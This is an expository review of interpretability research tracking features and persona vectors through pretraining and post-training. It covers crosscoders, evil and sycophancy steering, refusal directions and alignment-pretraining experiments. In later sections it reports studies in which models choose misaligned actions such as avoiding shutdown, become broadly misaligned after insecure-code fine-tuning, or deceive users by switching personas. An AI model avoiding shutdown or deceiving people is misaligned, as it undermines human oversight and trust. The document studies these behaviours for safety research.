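Because a feature can be present without affecting a given task, *Crosscoding Through Time* measures each feature's effect on grammar. The researchers trained crosscoders on groups of three checkpoints from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual BLOOM 1B. They picked the checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy or in the similarity of activations. For Pythia, the main group came from 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens by their count, or steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000. The first two lie on either side of the turning point.

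The researchers measured how much a model prefers the wrong verb as *m* = ln *p*(wrong) − ln *p*(right). A feature's indirect effect is the rise in *m* when its strength is set to 0. Suppose the right verb has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, and removing the feature changes these to 0.5 and 0.3. Then *m* rises from −1.10 to −0.51, an effect of 0.59. In practice, they estimated these effects from gradients. The relative indirect effect (RelIE) is each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect, ignoring signs. Effects of 0.59, 0.20 and 0.05 at three checkpoints give shares of 0.70, 0.24 and 0.06.

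The table gives these shares for some of the Pythia features that mattered most for agreement.

| Feature responds to | Step 512 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", including in "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
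| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features that detect particular words and word fragments lost influence during training, while grammatical features gained it. OLMo showed a similar trend over a longer period, up to 3 trillion tokens. In Pythia, accuracy on grammar tests rose from about 50% to over 90% by step 2,000 and then stayed flat, but new grammatical features kept appearing. Most of the influential features were shared between step 2,000 and the end of the run, though some clusters of features were influential at only one of those points.

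Consolidation looked different in BLOOM. After 6 billion training tokens, many of its detectors worked in only one language, such as one for the main verb in English. Later, more features worked across languages, including one that responds to "chief", "jefe" and "chefe". By 341 billion tokens, languages in the Latin script shared more of their top features. But a crosscoder can't show one feature widening from English to several languages, because a feature's activation on a given text is the same at every checkpoint. The change shows up as an English feature fading and a multilingual one appearing, even if the model gradually extended one mechanism.

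To check RelIE, the researchers ablated top features one at a time and compared the effects between checkpoints. In Pythia, the ratio of these effects had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with RelIE and 0.787 with the relative decoder norm, so decoder norms are an imperfect guide to what a task depends on. The high correlation for RelIE mainly confirms that its gradient estimate is accurate, because RelIE and ablation both measure the effect of removing the same feature on the same preference.

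RelIE also ignores signs, so a feature that helps early and does equal harm later gets the same share at both checkpoints, as if its role had lasted. Something like this happened in Dahiya and Blondin's study, where information at the repeated name went from hurting the answer to helping it. The crosscoder also captured the late model less well than the early one. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 nats at step 512 and by 0.54 at the end of training, where the probability of the correct token was typically lower by a factor of about 1.7. Some features that seem to have faded may therefore still be in the late model, but not captured by the crosscoder.

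### When a shared feature looks exclusive

The penalty that removes absent features can also remove weak ones. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls this complete shrinkage. The next table gives the best decoder norm for a feature with true strength *s*, using the cost formula from the earlier small case with *λ* = 1. In the last column, the penalty uses tanh *d*, which levels off at 1, instead of the length *d*. Ge and colleagues use a penalty of this kind, with an extra penalty for features that fire often.

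| True strength *s* | Decoder norm with the basic penalty | Decoder norm with the tanh penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.96 |

A feature with strength 0.4 at an early checkpoint and 2 at a late one would appear new at the late checkpoint under either penalty. The levelling-off penalty mainly protects the estimates for strong features.

Minder and colleagues also describe latent decoupling, where the crosscoder uses different entries for the same concept in different models. Suppose a concept is equally strong at two checkpoints. One shared feature with strength 1 and a norm of 1 at each checkpoint has a penalty of 2*λ*. Two features, each with strength 1 and a norm of 1 at only one of the checkpoints, have the same total penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. The only advantage of the shared version is that it uses fewer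 dictionary entries. The penalty of Ge and colleagues also adds up separately for each feature and checkpoint, so it doesn't discourage such splits either.

In Ge and colleagues' largest dictionary for Pythia 160M, three features responded to long stretches of repeated text, but each existed only during its own period of training. After step 2,000, almost exactly one feature represented this concept at any checkpoint. The number of features that took turns grew with the dictionary, from three among 6,144 entries to eight among 98,304. Ge and colleagues call such splits rare and find them mainly among features that fire often. They suggest that the model may have refined when the feature fires. If so, the split would reflect a real change, but counting feature lifetimes would still treat one lasting concept as several short-lived ones.

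To test for these errors, Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The basic crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model. For each one, they found the multiple *β* of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations *x* whenever the feature fires:

*β* = Σ *f* (*d* · *x*) / Σ *f*²‖*d*‖²

They then divided this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is exclusive to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the example with strengths 0.4 and 2, the ratio is 0.2, although the decoder norm suggests that the feature is absent from the weaker side.

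Many of the supposedly exclusive features were present in the base model. A crosscoder with the BatchTopK rule, which fixes the average number of active features instead of penalising their size, made far fewer such errors. Under this rule, splitting a shared feature in two uses up two of the allowed active features on a token instead of one. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and respond to unrelated things, so they deserve extra suspicion.

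*Crosscoding Through Time* uses the basic penalty, and RelIE does not protect against the errors this penalty can cause. If the crosscoder sets a feature's decoder norm to 0 at a checkpoint, removing the feature there has no effect, so its share is also 0. The preposition feature, with shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, is a good candidate for this error. By step 2,000, Pythia 1B already did well on grammar tests that include sentences with distracting nouns, so it probably had some representation of prepositions. Applying the ratio test of Minder and colleagues to the step-2,000 activations would show whether the feature was really new.

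### Lasting features and fading detectors

Ge and colleagues find that most features persist after they form, while *Crosscoding Through Time* finds that low-level detectors fade. Much of the difference arises because the main Pythia comparison in *Crosscoding Through Time* starts at step 512, before the wave of new features. The detectors for fragments and single words at that step resemble Ge and colleagues' initialisation features, which also decay. Both studies find more continuity after step 2,000.

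The studies also measure different things. Suppose the "-ans" detector kept a decoder norm of 0.8 throughout training, while features for plural nouns took over its role in choosing the verb. Ge and colleagues would count the detector as persistent, but RelIE would show it fading. Both results would be correct, because the information would remain in the layer after the model had largely stopped using it for agreement. The studies also cover different groups of features. *Crosscoding Through Time* plots the 100 features with the largest effects out of 16,384, or 0.6% of the dictionary, and all 100 could be replaced even if most features last.

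Some disagreement may remain, because a few features in *Crosscoding Through Time* matter at step 2,000 and hardly at all by the end. To find out whether these features disappear, researchers could track their decoder norms and their effects on agreement across all 32 of Ge and colleagues' checkpoints. If a feature's norm stays high while its effect falls, the model still has the feature but has stopped relying on it. If both fall, researchers could use the ratio test to check whether the concept is gone or has only moved to another dictionary entry.

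## Directions for character traits across pretraining

A crosscoder learns whatever features best reconstruct the activations, and these may not include one for a trait that a researcher cares about, such as sycophancy. Researchers can instead build a direction for that trait, called a persona vector, at each checkpoint and compare the results. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked four persona vectors through the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B: evil (wanting to harm or manipulate people), sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous.

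### Building a persona vector from a base model

Researchers first extracted persona vectors from chat models, by instructing the model to show a trait. A base model, which has had no post-training, doesn't reliably follow instructions, but it does continue text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore wrote openings for it to continue, all about a character called Alex. For each trait and checkpoint, they took four steps:

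1. They described Alex as having the trait or its opposite, then started a situation, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". They combined five pairs of descriptions with 20 situations.
2. The model continued the text for up to 64 tokens.
3. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They kept only coherent continuations that expressed the intended character, with a threshold of 50 on both scores.
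4. They averaged the residual stream at one layer over the tokens of the kept continuations, and subtracted one average from the other.

If *h̄*⁺ is the average for the trait and *h̄*⁻ the average for its opposite, the persona vector is

*v* = *h̄*⁺ − *h̄*⁻

They steered with the formula from the first section, in which *c* is the length of the added vector as a fraction of a typical activation's length. For most traits in Olmo 3, *c* was 0.5. They tested each vector on 20 new situations with no description of Alex's character, and measured the effect as the average trait score with steering minus the average without it.

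In one example, after 21 billion tokens of pretraining (0.34% of the run), the unsteered model continued "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business" by writing that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them. The judge scored the steered continuation 89.5 for evil and 61.6 for coherence.

### When each trait becomes steerable

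The 17 checkpoints covered training from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, including midtraining. The first usable vectors appeared at about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of the run, but the traits differed in when and how strongly they could be steered.

| Trait | During pretraining | Effect of steering after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | Near full strength at about 12 billion tokens | Rises after supervised fine-tuning, falls after preference optimisation |
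| Sycophantic | Clearly steerable by 21 billion tokens | Rises after supervised fine-tuning, falls after preference optimisation |
| Impolite | Clearly steerable by 21 billion tokens | Falls after supervised fine-tuning |
| Humorous | Weak at 21 billion tokens and still weak at the end | Rises after supervised fine-tuning |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that traits appear in order of how common and how simple they are in the training text. For example, evil characters are common online, while jokes require skills that the base model is still acquiring. This explanation is plausible but untested, as it rests on only four traits.

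The method can't find a vector until the model writes text coherent enough to pass the filter, so these directions had formed by 0.22% of pretraining at the latest and may have existed earlier. The share of continuations that passed the filter generally rose during training, but vectors from checkpoints where few passed could steer as strongly as later ones, so the pass rate is a poor guide to a direction's strength.

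Running the early checkpoints on continuations written by the finished model could avoid this limit, since the early checkpoints would not have to produce the text, only process it. This would also remove a confound. In the present design each checkpoint writes its own text, so a vector can change simply because the text does.

### What a cosine of 0.3 means

The earliest usable vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, and this similarity rose steadily as training continued. Even the initial 0.3 is about 19 times the typical cosine for random directions. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used a stricter baseline for Olmo 3 7B, drawing random directions that vary in the same way as the model's activations, and 95% of the resulting cosines were below 0.07. That baseline was for a refusal direction, so it is only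 a rough guide for character traits, but 0.3 is well above it.

The early vector is therefore related to the final one, but the angle between them is about 73 degrees. An early vector of length 1 has a component of length 0.3 along the final direction and one of length 0.95 perpendicular to it. With *c* = 0.5, adding the early vector shifts the final model's activations by 0.15 of a typical activation length along the final direction and by 0.48 perpendicular to it.

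The cosine doesn't show whether the shared part or the perpendicular part of the early vector changes the text. A push of 0.15 along the final vector could be enough, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues used that strength for impoliteness in the base version of Apertus 8B. Steering with each part separately would settle the question. If the shared part is responsible for the change, the early vector at 0.5 should have about the same effect as the final vector at 0.15. If the perpendicular part also raises the trait score, several directions in the model produce the same behaviour, and we could infer little about persistence from a low cosine.

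There is already some evidence that a trait can have several directions. For the evil trait, Moskvoretskii and colleagues also built vectors from short dialogues in which Alex speaks next and from stories. Any two of the three methods gave vectors with a cosine below 0.5, although each vector could steer text of the other kinds. Replacing the judge with DeepSeek-V4-Flash while keeping the prompts gave nearly the same vectors, with cosines of at least 0.93. Changing the prompt style therefore moves the vector almost as far as all of pretraining after the first 0.22%, so a cosine of 0.3 should not be taken to mean that 70% of the trait has been replaced.

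Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints were much more alike, and the largest changes came early. As with CKA, small changes between neighbours can add up. There were 14 steps between the first usable checkpoint and the last. If the vector turned in an unrelated direction at each step, a cosine of 0.92 per step would reduce the cosine between the first and last vectors to 0.31.

### The trait itself changes

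The trait directions may turn partly because the model's evil and sycophantic text changes during pretraining. A language-model judge sorted the evil continuations by four motives from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, retaliation for a wounded ego, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism. Ego and ideals were rare at every checkpoint, while sadism became more common early in training. The judge also checked the sycophantic continuations for emotional validation, acceptance of a false premise, and indirectness (not openly addressing a problematic view). Indirectness declined throughout pretraining.

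These labels describe the text used to build the vectors, not the text that the vectors produce, and the prompts partly determine which motives come up. The human check on the motive labels was also small, with only six cases of sadism, all of which the judge identified correctly.

The "sycophantic" direction may also change in meaning during pretraining, starting out closer to general pleasantness. In one prompt, Alex's manager asks whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. The model steered at 21 billion tokens continues with a happy office in which everyone loves Alex. The judge scores this 79.2 for sycophancy, although Alex doesn't flatter anyone. One example can't establish that the direction's meaning changes, but it is a reason to read early outputs as well as their scores.

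### Controls and the judge

The random and shuffled-label controls described earlier covered five checkpoints, with three seeds each. They mostly lowered the sycophancy score, while the real vector raised it by up to 42.5 points. This shows that not just any disturbance of the same size would look like a trait.

However, neither control shows that the vectors are specific to their traits. Evil and impolite changed in parallel over training, and an impolite vector might well raise evil scores. Testing every vector against every trait would show how much their effects overlap.

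Human raters agreed with the judge on 91% of the comparisons, but in each pair the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. The agreement therefore shows that the judge gets clear cases right, but not whether a five-point difference between two checkpoints is meaningful.

The results also varied widely. On the finished base model, the standard evil vector raised the score by 11.2 points out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.5 between continuations. These numbers would be consistent with a model that wrote something strongly evil in about one continuation out of eight and otherwise wrote as usual.

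### After post-training

Post-training of Olmo 3 has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers, and a final stage of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the model after each stage with vectors from base checkpoints, without refitting them.

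Vectors from before 100 billion tokens of pretraining still steered the fully post-trained model, though later vectors generally worked better. The directions therefore persisted, as the first section defines persistence, through changes in both training data and objective. Most of the reduction in the evil and sycophantic vectors' effect came from DPO, and reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly more.

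The evil effect may rise after SFT because the SFT model responds more strongly to steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the rise to vectors being easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but that can't explain this test, because the vectors came from the base model. They also steered the SFT model with chat prompts rather than text about Alex, so part of the difference between base and post-trained models may come from the format.

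Apertus 8B mostly gave the same results. Vectors worked from its first published checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens, and changed direction less over training, probably because the first checkpoint comes so late. Sadism grew, as in Olmo 3, but indirectness did not decline. Humour was easier to steer than in Olmo 3, and the post-trained model was less resistant to steering.

Evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, 87% of the way through the run, barely steered the post-trained Apertus, while early impolite and sycophantic vectors mostly kept working. A general suppression of evil can't fully explain this, because the latest evil vectors did work. The early ones must have lacked something that the late ones had.

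The exact point is uncertain because the researchers averaged results over groups of checkpoints, and 13 trillion is the edge of one group. They also steered less strongly for evil (0.3) than for sycophancy (0.5) or impoliteness (0.7). Stronger steering might have revealed some effect from the early evil vectors, but it could also have made the text incoherent. Even so, the result suggests that an early direction that steers the base model may stop working after post-training.

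### Emotions and truth

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about persistence with Amber, a 7B model with 360 published checkpoints. They took a truthfulness vector from the checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the fine-tuned chat model. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% when they used the chat model's own vector. This is good evidence that a direction from the middle of pretraining can survive fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether a direction from the first percent can.

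In one study, steering towards emotions began to work much later in training. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, tried to steer checkpoints of the model CrystalCoder towards anger and saw no clear effect until about 68% of the way through training. Effects for sadness, surprise and disgust came later still and were inconclusive at the end of training. The model could express anger in response to prompts well before steering worked.

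Much of the conflict between the CrystalCoder and Olmo 3 results probably comes from the method. The CrystalCoder researchers lightly fine-tuned every checkpoint, then took the direction of greatest variation among the differences in activations between paired prompts, a direction that is mostly noise early in training. They also multiplied this vector by 40 at every checkpoint, regardless of the length of the activations. A push of length 40 is half as long as an activation of length 80 but a tenth as long as one of length 400. Repeating the experiment with a push scaled to the activations, as in the Olmo 3 study, would show how much of the delay is real.

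A model's truth direction seems to develop slowly because the model has to memorise facts first. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a model learns to tell true from false because false statements cluster together in text, so noticing one helps to predict the next. In news articles, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. To notice a falsehood, the model must compare the text with facts it has already memorised.

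They tested this order on Pythia 6.9B, using prompts in which a factual statement followed other statements that were either all true or all false. The probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true context above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC for true or false context |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
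| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Memorising and telling true from false overlap in Pythia, whereas they were distinct phases in the study's small artificial network. That network separated true from false through its normalisation step, which rescales each activation vector, but the study found no evidence for this mechanism in Pythia.

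The number of labelled examples can also affect when a direction appears to form. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to spot false statements in finished Qwen2.5 models. The probe on a model with 0.5 billion parameters needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best error, while the probe on a model with 72 billion needed 240. If early checkpoints behave like small models, a probe trained on few labels will make a direction appear to form later than it did.

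### Refusal forms late

The clearest counterexample to early formation is the direction that makes a chat model refuse harmful requests. Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction from the difference between the base Olmo 3 7B's activations on harmful and harmless requests, and compared it with the post-trained model's refusal direction. The table lists this comparison alongside other directions in Olmo models. *Evaluation awareness* here means a direction that tracks whether a prompt looks like a test.

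| Direction | Cosine, earlier in pretraining with its end | Cosine, end of pretraining with post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors | about 0.3 at 13 billion tokens | – |
| Moral content | 0.87 at step 1,000 | 0.76 |
| Evaluation awareness, 7B and 32B | – | 0.72 and 0.83 |
| Refusal | 0.93 at the first of 13 late checkpoints | 0.155 |

The base model's refusal direction stabilized during pretraining, but it differed from the final direction. Over those 13 checkpoints, its cosine similarity with the final direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, about twice the stricter baseline. So there was a weak precursor, but late pretraining did not strengthen it.

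The direction for moral content, by contrast, was close to its final one by step 1,000. Reblitz-Richardson measured it on fixed texts about moral and neutral events, which may be why it looks much more stable than the persona vectors. A probe separated the two kinds of text perfectly at every checkpoint. A task that easy may depend largely on vocabulary, so Reblitz-Richardson's term "moral comprehension" is probably too strong for the early checkpoints.

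SFT rotated the moral directions by about 40 degrees, and DPO and reinforcement learning then left them unchanged. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern, with cosines of at least 0.998 between directions from the post-trained stages. If persona vectors behave similarly, steering has less effect at DPO because the model responds differently to the direction, not because the direction itself changed.

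*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) supports the view that refusal develops late in training. In released OLMo checkpoints, removing the estimated refusal direction from the base model had almost no effect on refusals because the model rarely refused anyway. From SFT onwards, removing the direction reduced refusals, and the reduction was larger after DPO than before it.

An older paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), seems to contradict this. It took the refusal direction from chat models and found that base models' activations already lined up with it on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. It explained this as fine-tuning repurposing an existing direction. The models differ, but both results could hold even in a single model. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by a vector of length 10 in the base model. With a cosine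 of 0.155, only 1.55 of that lies along the later refusal direction. If prompts otherwise vary by just 0.5 along it, the two groups are still clearly separate. The base model would distinguish harmful prompts along that direction without using it to refuse, and the direction would not be the main difference between the two groups.

Base directions can still be useful for steering refusal despite its late formation. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), adding the base model's refusal direction to an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B made it refuse 85% of inputs, a higher rate than the same direction produced in the base model. The direction transferred less well to the instruct version, much as DPO weakened the persona vectors in Olmo 3.

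Directions extracted from later models can also steer earlier ones. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracted a direction for the default assistant character from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to their base models. The base models then tended to describe themselves like helpful human characters and mentioned spiritual or religious purposes less. The assistant character therefore seems to draw on human types that the models had already learned, with associations such as being an AI added later. The experiment used base models only from the end of pretraining, so it doesn't show when those types formed.

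## Whether lasting representations mean lasting values

Some of Olmo 3's trait directions form very early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. This suggests that developers could make good behaviour hard to undo by building it in from the start. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Representations of character traits form early in pretraining.
2. They persist to the end of training.
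3. They control behaviour.
4. Post-training adjusts them without replacing them.
5. Therefore, values that developers instil early will last.

The evidence for the premises is fairly good for a few traits in a few open models, although refusal seems to be an exception. But the premises are about representations and the conclusion is about values, so the argument needs a link between the two.

### The case for building values in early

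The best-developed theory behind the argument is in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an Anthropic essay. It proposes that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, drawn from the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

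The formal version of *the persona selection model* treats pretraining as producing a probability distribution over possible Assistants. Each post-training example is evidence that raises the probability of the personas more likely to respond that way. Suppose a pretrained model assigns 80% probability to an honest Assistant and 20% to a manipulative one. In one post-training example, the Assistant admits a mistake, which the honest persona would do 60% of the time and the manipulative one 20%. The honest persona's probability rises to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.04), or 92%.

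Marks and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model typically still work on its post-trained version. Features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm fire when people in pretraining text show those traits, and strengthening these features makes the Assistant show them too. The team recommends adding examples of admirable AI systems to the training data, but their theory covers pretraining as a whole, and they make no separate claim about its first percent.

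Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that developers should intervene on personas during pretraining, "especially in its earliest stages", by filtering data or by changing the training method or architecture. In their summary, pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it.

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, go further by proposing to commit to a set of values from the first training token. They would rewrite the training text as the experience of a single narrator, so the text of *Moby Dick* would follow a remark such as "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*." The material would progress from simple definitions of honesty to difficult ethical dilemmas. They expect this to make a model's knowledge, skills and values much harder to separate. They report no experiments and accept that the approach may not be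 enough on its own.

The strongest version of the argument is that post-training is short and most easily selects from what pretraining has already developed. If the only well-developed AI character in the training text is honest, post-training starts with most of the probability on an honest Assistant, and later fine-tuning has no well-developed dishonest character to bring out.

### Representing a trait and having it

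A direction for evil lets a model represent evil, and well-behaved models have one too. A model needs some representation of evil to predict what a villain will do next or to recognise a harmful request. In the main test by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, the finished base model of Olmo 3 had an evil direction but rarely expressed the trait without steering, averaging only 1.5 out of 100 for evil.

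A model's values depend on which traits are active by default, when nobody is steering it or asking it to play a part. One way to measure this is

*D* = (*h̄*ₐ − *h̄*₀) · *v* / (*μ*‖*v*‖)

where *h̄*ₐ is the average activation while the model answers ordinary requests, *h̄*₀ is its average on neutral text, *v* is the persona vector and *μ* is the typical length of an activation. *D* has the same units as the steering strength *c*. Suppose two models have exactly the same evil vector, but *D* is 0.02 in one and 0.4 in the other. The cosine between their vectors is 1, so a study of directions would find no difference. Yet the second model behaves roughly as if someone were constantly steering it towards evil at nearly the strength used in the Olmo 3 experiments.

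A model's defaults can change while the representation stays. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 text in which a coin flip would decide between a task it tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, then measured the probability it gave each outcome as the next word. In one example, it gave 88% to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Across 50 versions, the post-trained model strongly favoured the preferred outcome, while the pretrained model it came from was typically close to 50%, so this preference appeared after pretraining.

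Marks and colleagues could reply that post-training selected a helpful character whose preferences were already in the pretrained model. Even if that is true, post-training would still be choosing among options that pretraining supplies. The choice also seems weakly fixed. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that post-training moves a model to one region of the space of personas but "only loosely tethers" it there. Emotional conversations, for example, can make a model drift from its usual character.

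### The same direction can respond to different inputs

A direction can stay fixed while the situations that activate it change. Suppose that early in training, a sycophancy direction is active when a character in a story speaks to a powerful boss, and that after post-training it is also active whenever a user states an opinion. The cosine similarity between the early and late directions is 1, and steering has the same effect at both points, but only the later model flatters its users.

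Fine-tuning experiments show how easily training can set such conditions. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to act like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it acted like the evil one. In another experiment, models trained to write insecure code became broadly misaligned if the training prompts had not asked for insecure code, but not if they had. The training responses were essentially the same in both cases, so the difference came from the situation in which the models learned to give them.

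A model can also mislead people while its active persona is not being deceptive. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Post-training then trains the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about them, so a direction for deception might stay inactive.

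Crosscoders can't detect a change in which prompts activate a direction, since all checkpoints share one activation per feature. A simple alternative is to run the same prompts through every checkpoint, rank the prompts at each one by how strongly they activate the direction, and compare the rankings.

### Early directions and later data

Early formation doesn't show that early data fixed the result, since later text kept refining the persona vectors in Olmo 3.

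Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that trait directions form without explicit training towards them, which suggests that the directions help the model predict text. If so, almost any large collection of writing about people would produce them. The particular documents in the first percent of training might then matter very little, because the remaining 99% would have produced much the same directions anyway.

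A direction can last while an early choice of values does not. As a toy calculation, suppose that the default level of a trait moves towards whatever the current text supports, closing half of the gap every 100 billion tokens. Olmo 3's main run would halve a gap created at the start about 59 times, leaving practically nothing, while the direction could stay the same throughout.

Real training may not erase early differences so completely, because it does not push the model to remove differences that do not affect the loss. When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention in BERT for the first 1% of training, the finished model's predictions remained slightly different. Values learned early would be most likely to last if later text neither supported nor contradicted them.

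### Changing what a model reads about AI

Experiments on the training data test the conclusion more directly than measurements of directions do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They compared four versions:

- *Unfiltered*: ordinary text, including what people write about AI.
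- *Filtered*: the same text without most discussion of AI.
- *Misalignment upsampled*: ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly.
- *Alignment upsampled*: ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes situations and behave well.

They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations from one set of questions, taken from articles, but not from the other set, taken from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives results on the article questions after every model received the same SFT and DPO, with a system prompt that described the assistant as helpful, harmless and honest.

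| Version | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | above 9% |
| Misalignment upsampled | 51% | 40% | between 9% and 34% |
| Alignment upsampled | 9% | 6% | 9% |

This is good evidence that pretraining text about AI affects what a model does by default, and that the effect can survive post-training. The improvement on the textbook questions also shows that the model did more than memorise answers.

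The results for bad examples fit the argument less well. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the base model slightly worse on the article questions, but after post-training it did better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has seen more of it.

The timing results are also evidence against the claim that early training matters most. Tice and colleagues also trained versions with synthetic documents added only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of which were synthetic. In the base models, the later the documents started, the more they changed behaviour. After post-training, models that had seen good examples throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that had seen them only at the end. The early examples added little,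 although the model trained on them throughout had seen about ten times as many synthetic tokens. Each version had only one training seed, so the two-point gap could also be chance.

A test of early values needs altered data early in the run and ordinary data afterwards, and none of these versions had that. Tice and colleagues also measured choices, not internal directions, so the results don't show whether the lasting effect comes from a persona vector, its default activation or something else.

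*The persona selection model* suggests one reason why the difference survived post-training. If every post-training example is twice as likely from an honest persona as from a manipulative one, ten examples multiply the odds of honesty by 1,024. Starting odds of honesty of 1 to 10 and 10 to 1 become about 102 to 1 and 10,240 to 1, so both models end up honest. But if both personas would have given the same responses, the odds don't change. The post-training safety data in this study was mostly about misuse, such as requests for toxic content, whereas the test questions were about deception and seeking power. Tice and colleagues use this mismatch to explain why their best model got slightly worse after post-training. It may also explain why the effect of pretraining lasted, since post-training did little to target the behaviours they measured.

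### Starting safety training at different times

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote harmful web text to explain its dangers and added examples of refusals and moral lessons throughout pretraining. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. They also marked harmful passages with a special tag and found that the model's association with the tag was less robust when it learned the tag only during fine-tuning. This supports the idea that pretraining can embed behaviour more deeply than later training.

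Maini and colleagues also argue that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. They rely mainly on unlearning research, which mostly tries to make models forget information. A model may well retain information about how to do something harmful while refusing to provide it, so this research doesn't show that a disposition to be harmful, or harmless, is as hard to remove.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of the run. Before that point, the models saw only safe text. With ordinary text generation, the base models that first saw the rewritten text and refusals at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe.

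Starting from the beginning instead helped linear probes separate safe from harmful text more cleanly, and a method that used the harmfulness tag to avoid bad continuations worked best on those models. The models with the clearest internal distinction between safe and harmful text were therefore not the safest by default, which would be expected if representing harm and avoiding it are separate properties.

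This study can't show how long the effects of early training last, because every model that started the interventions continued them to the end. Models that started earlier also saw more safety data, so the results mix the effect of timing with the effect of quantity.

### Fine-tuning that brings out an existing persona

The insecure-code result is an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced this in OpenAI's GPT-4o to features that became more active after the fine-tuning. Strengthening one of them, the "toxic persona" feature, made the misaligned behaviour more common, and weakening it made the behaviour less common. The same feature was active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

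The feature could have been a side effect of the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying a small set of persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning, then intervening on them and comparing the results with matched random controls. This is better evidence that the fine-tuning used something already in the model. But the directions could still have formed late in pretraining or even during post-training.

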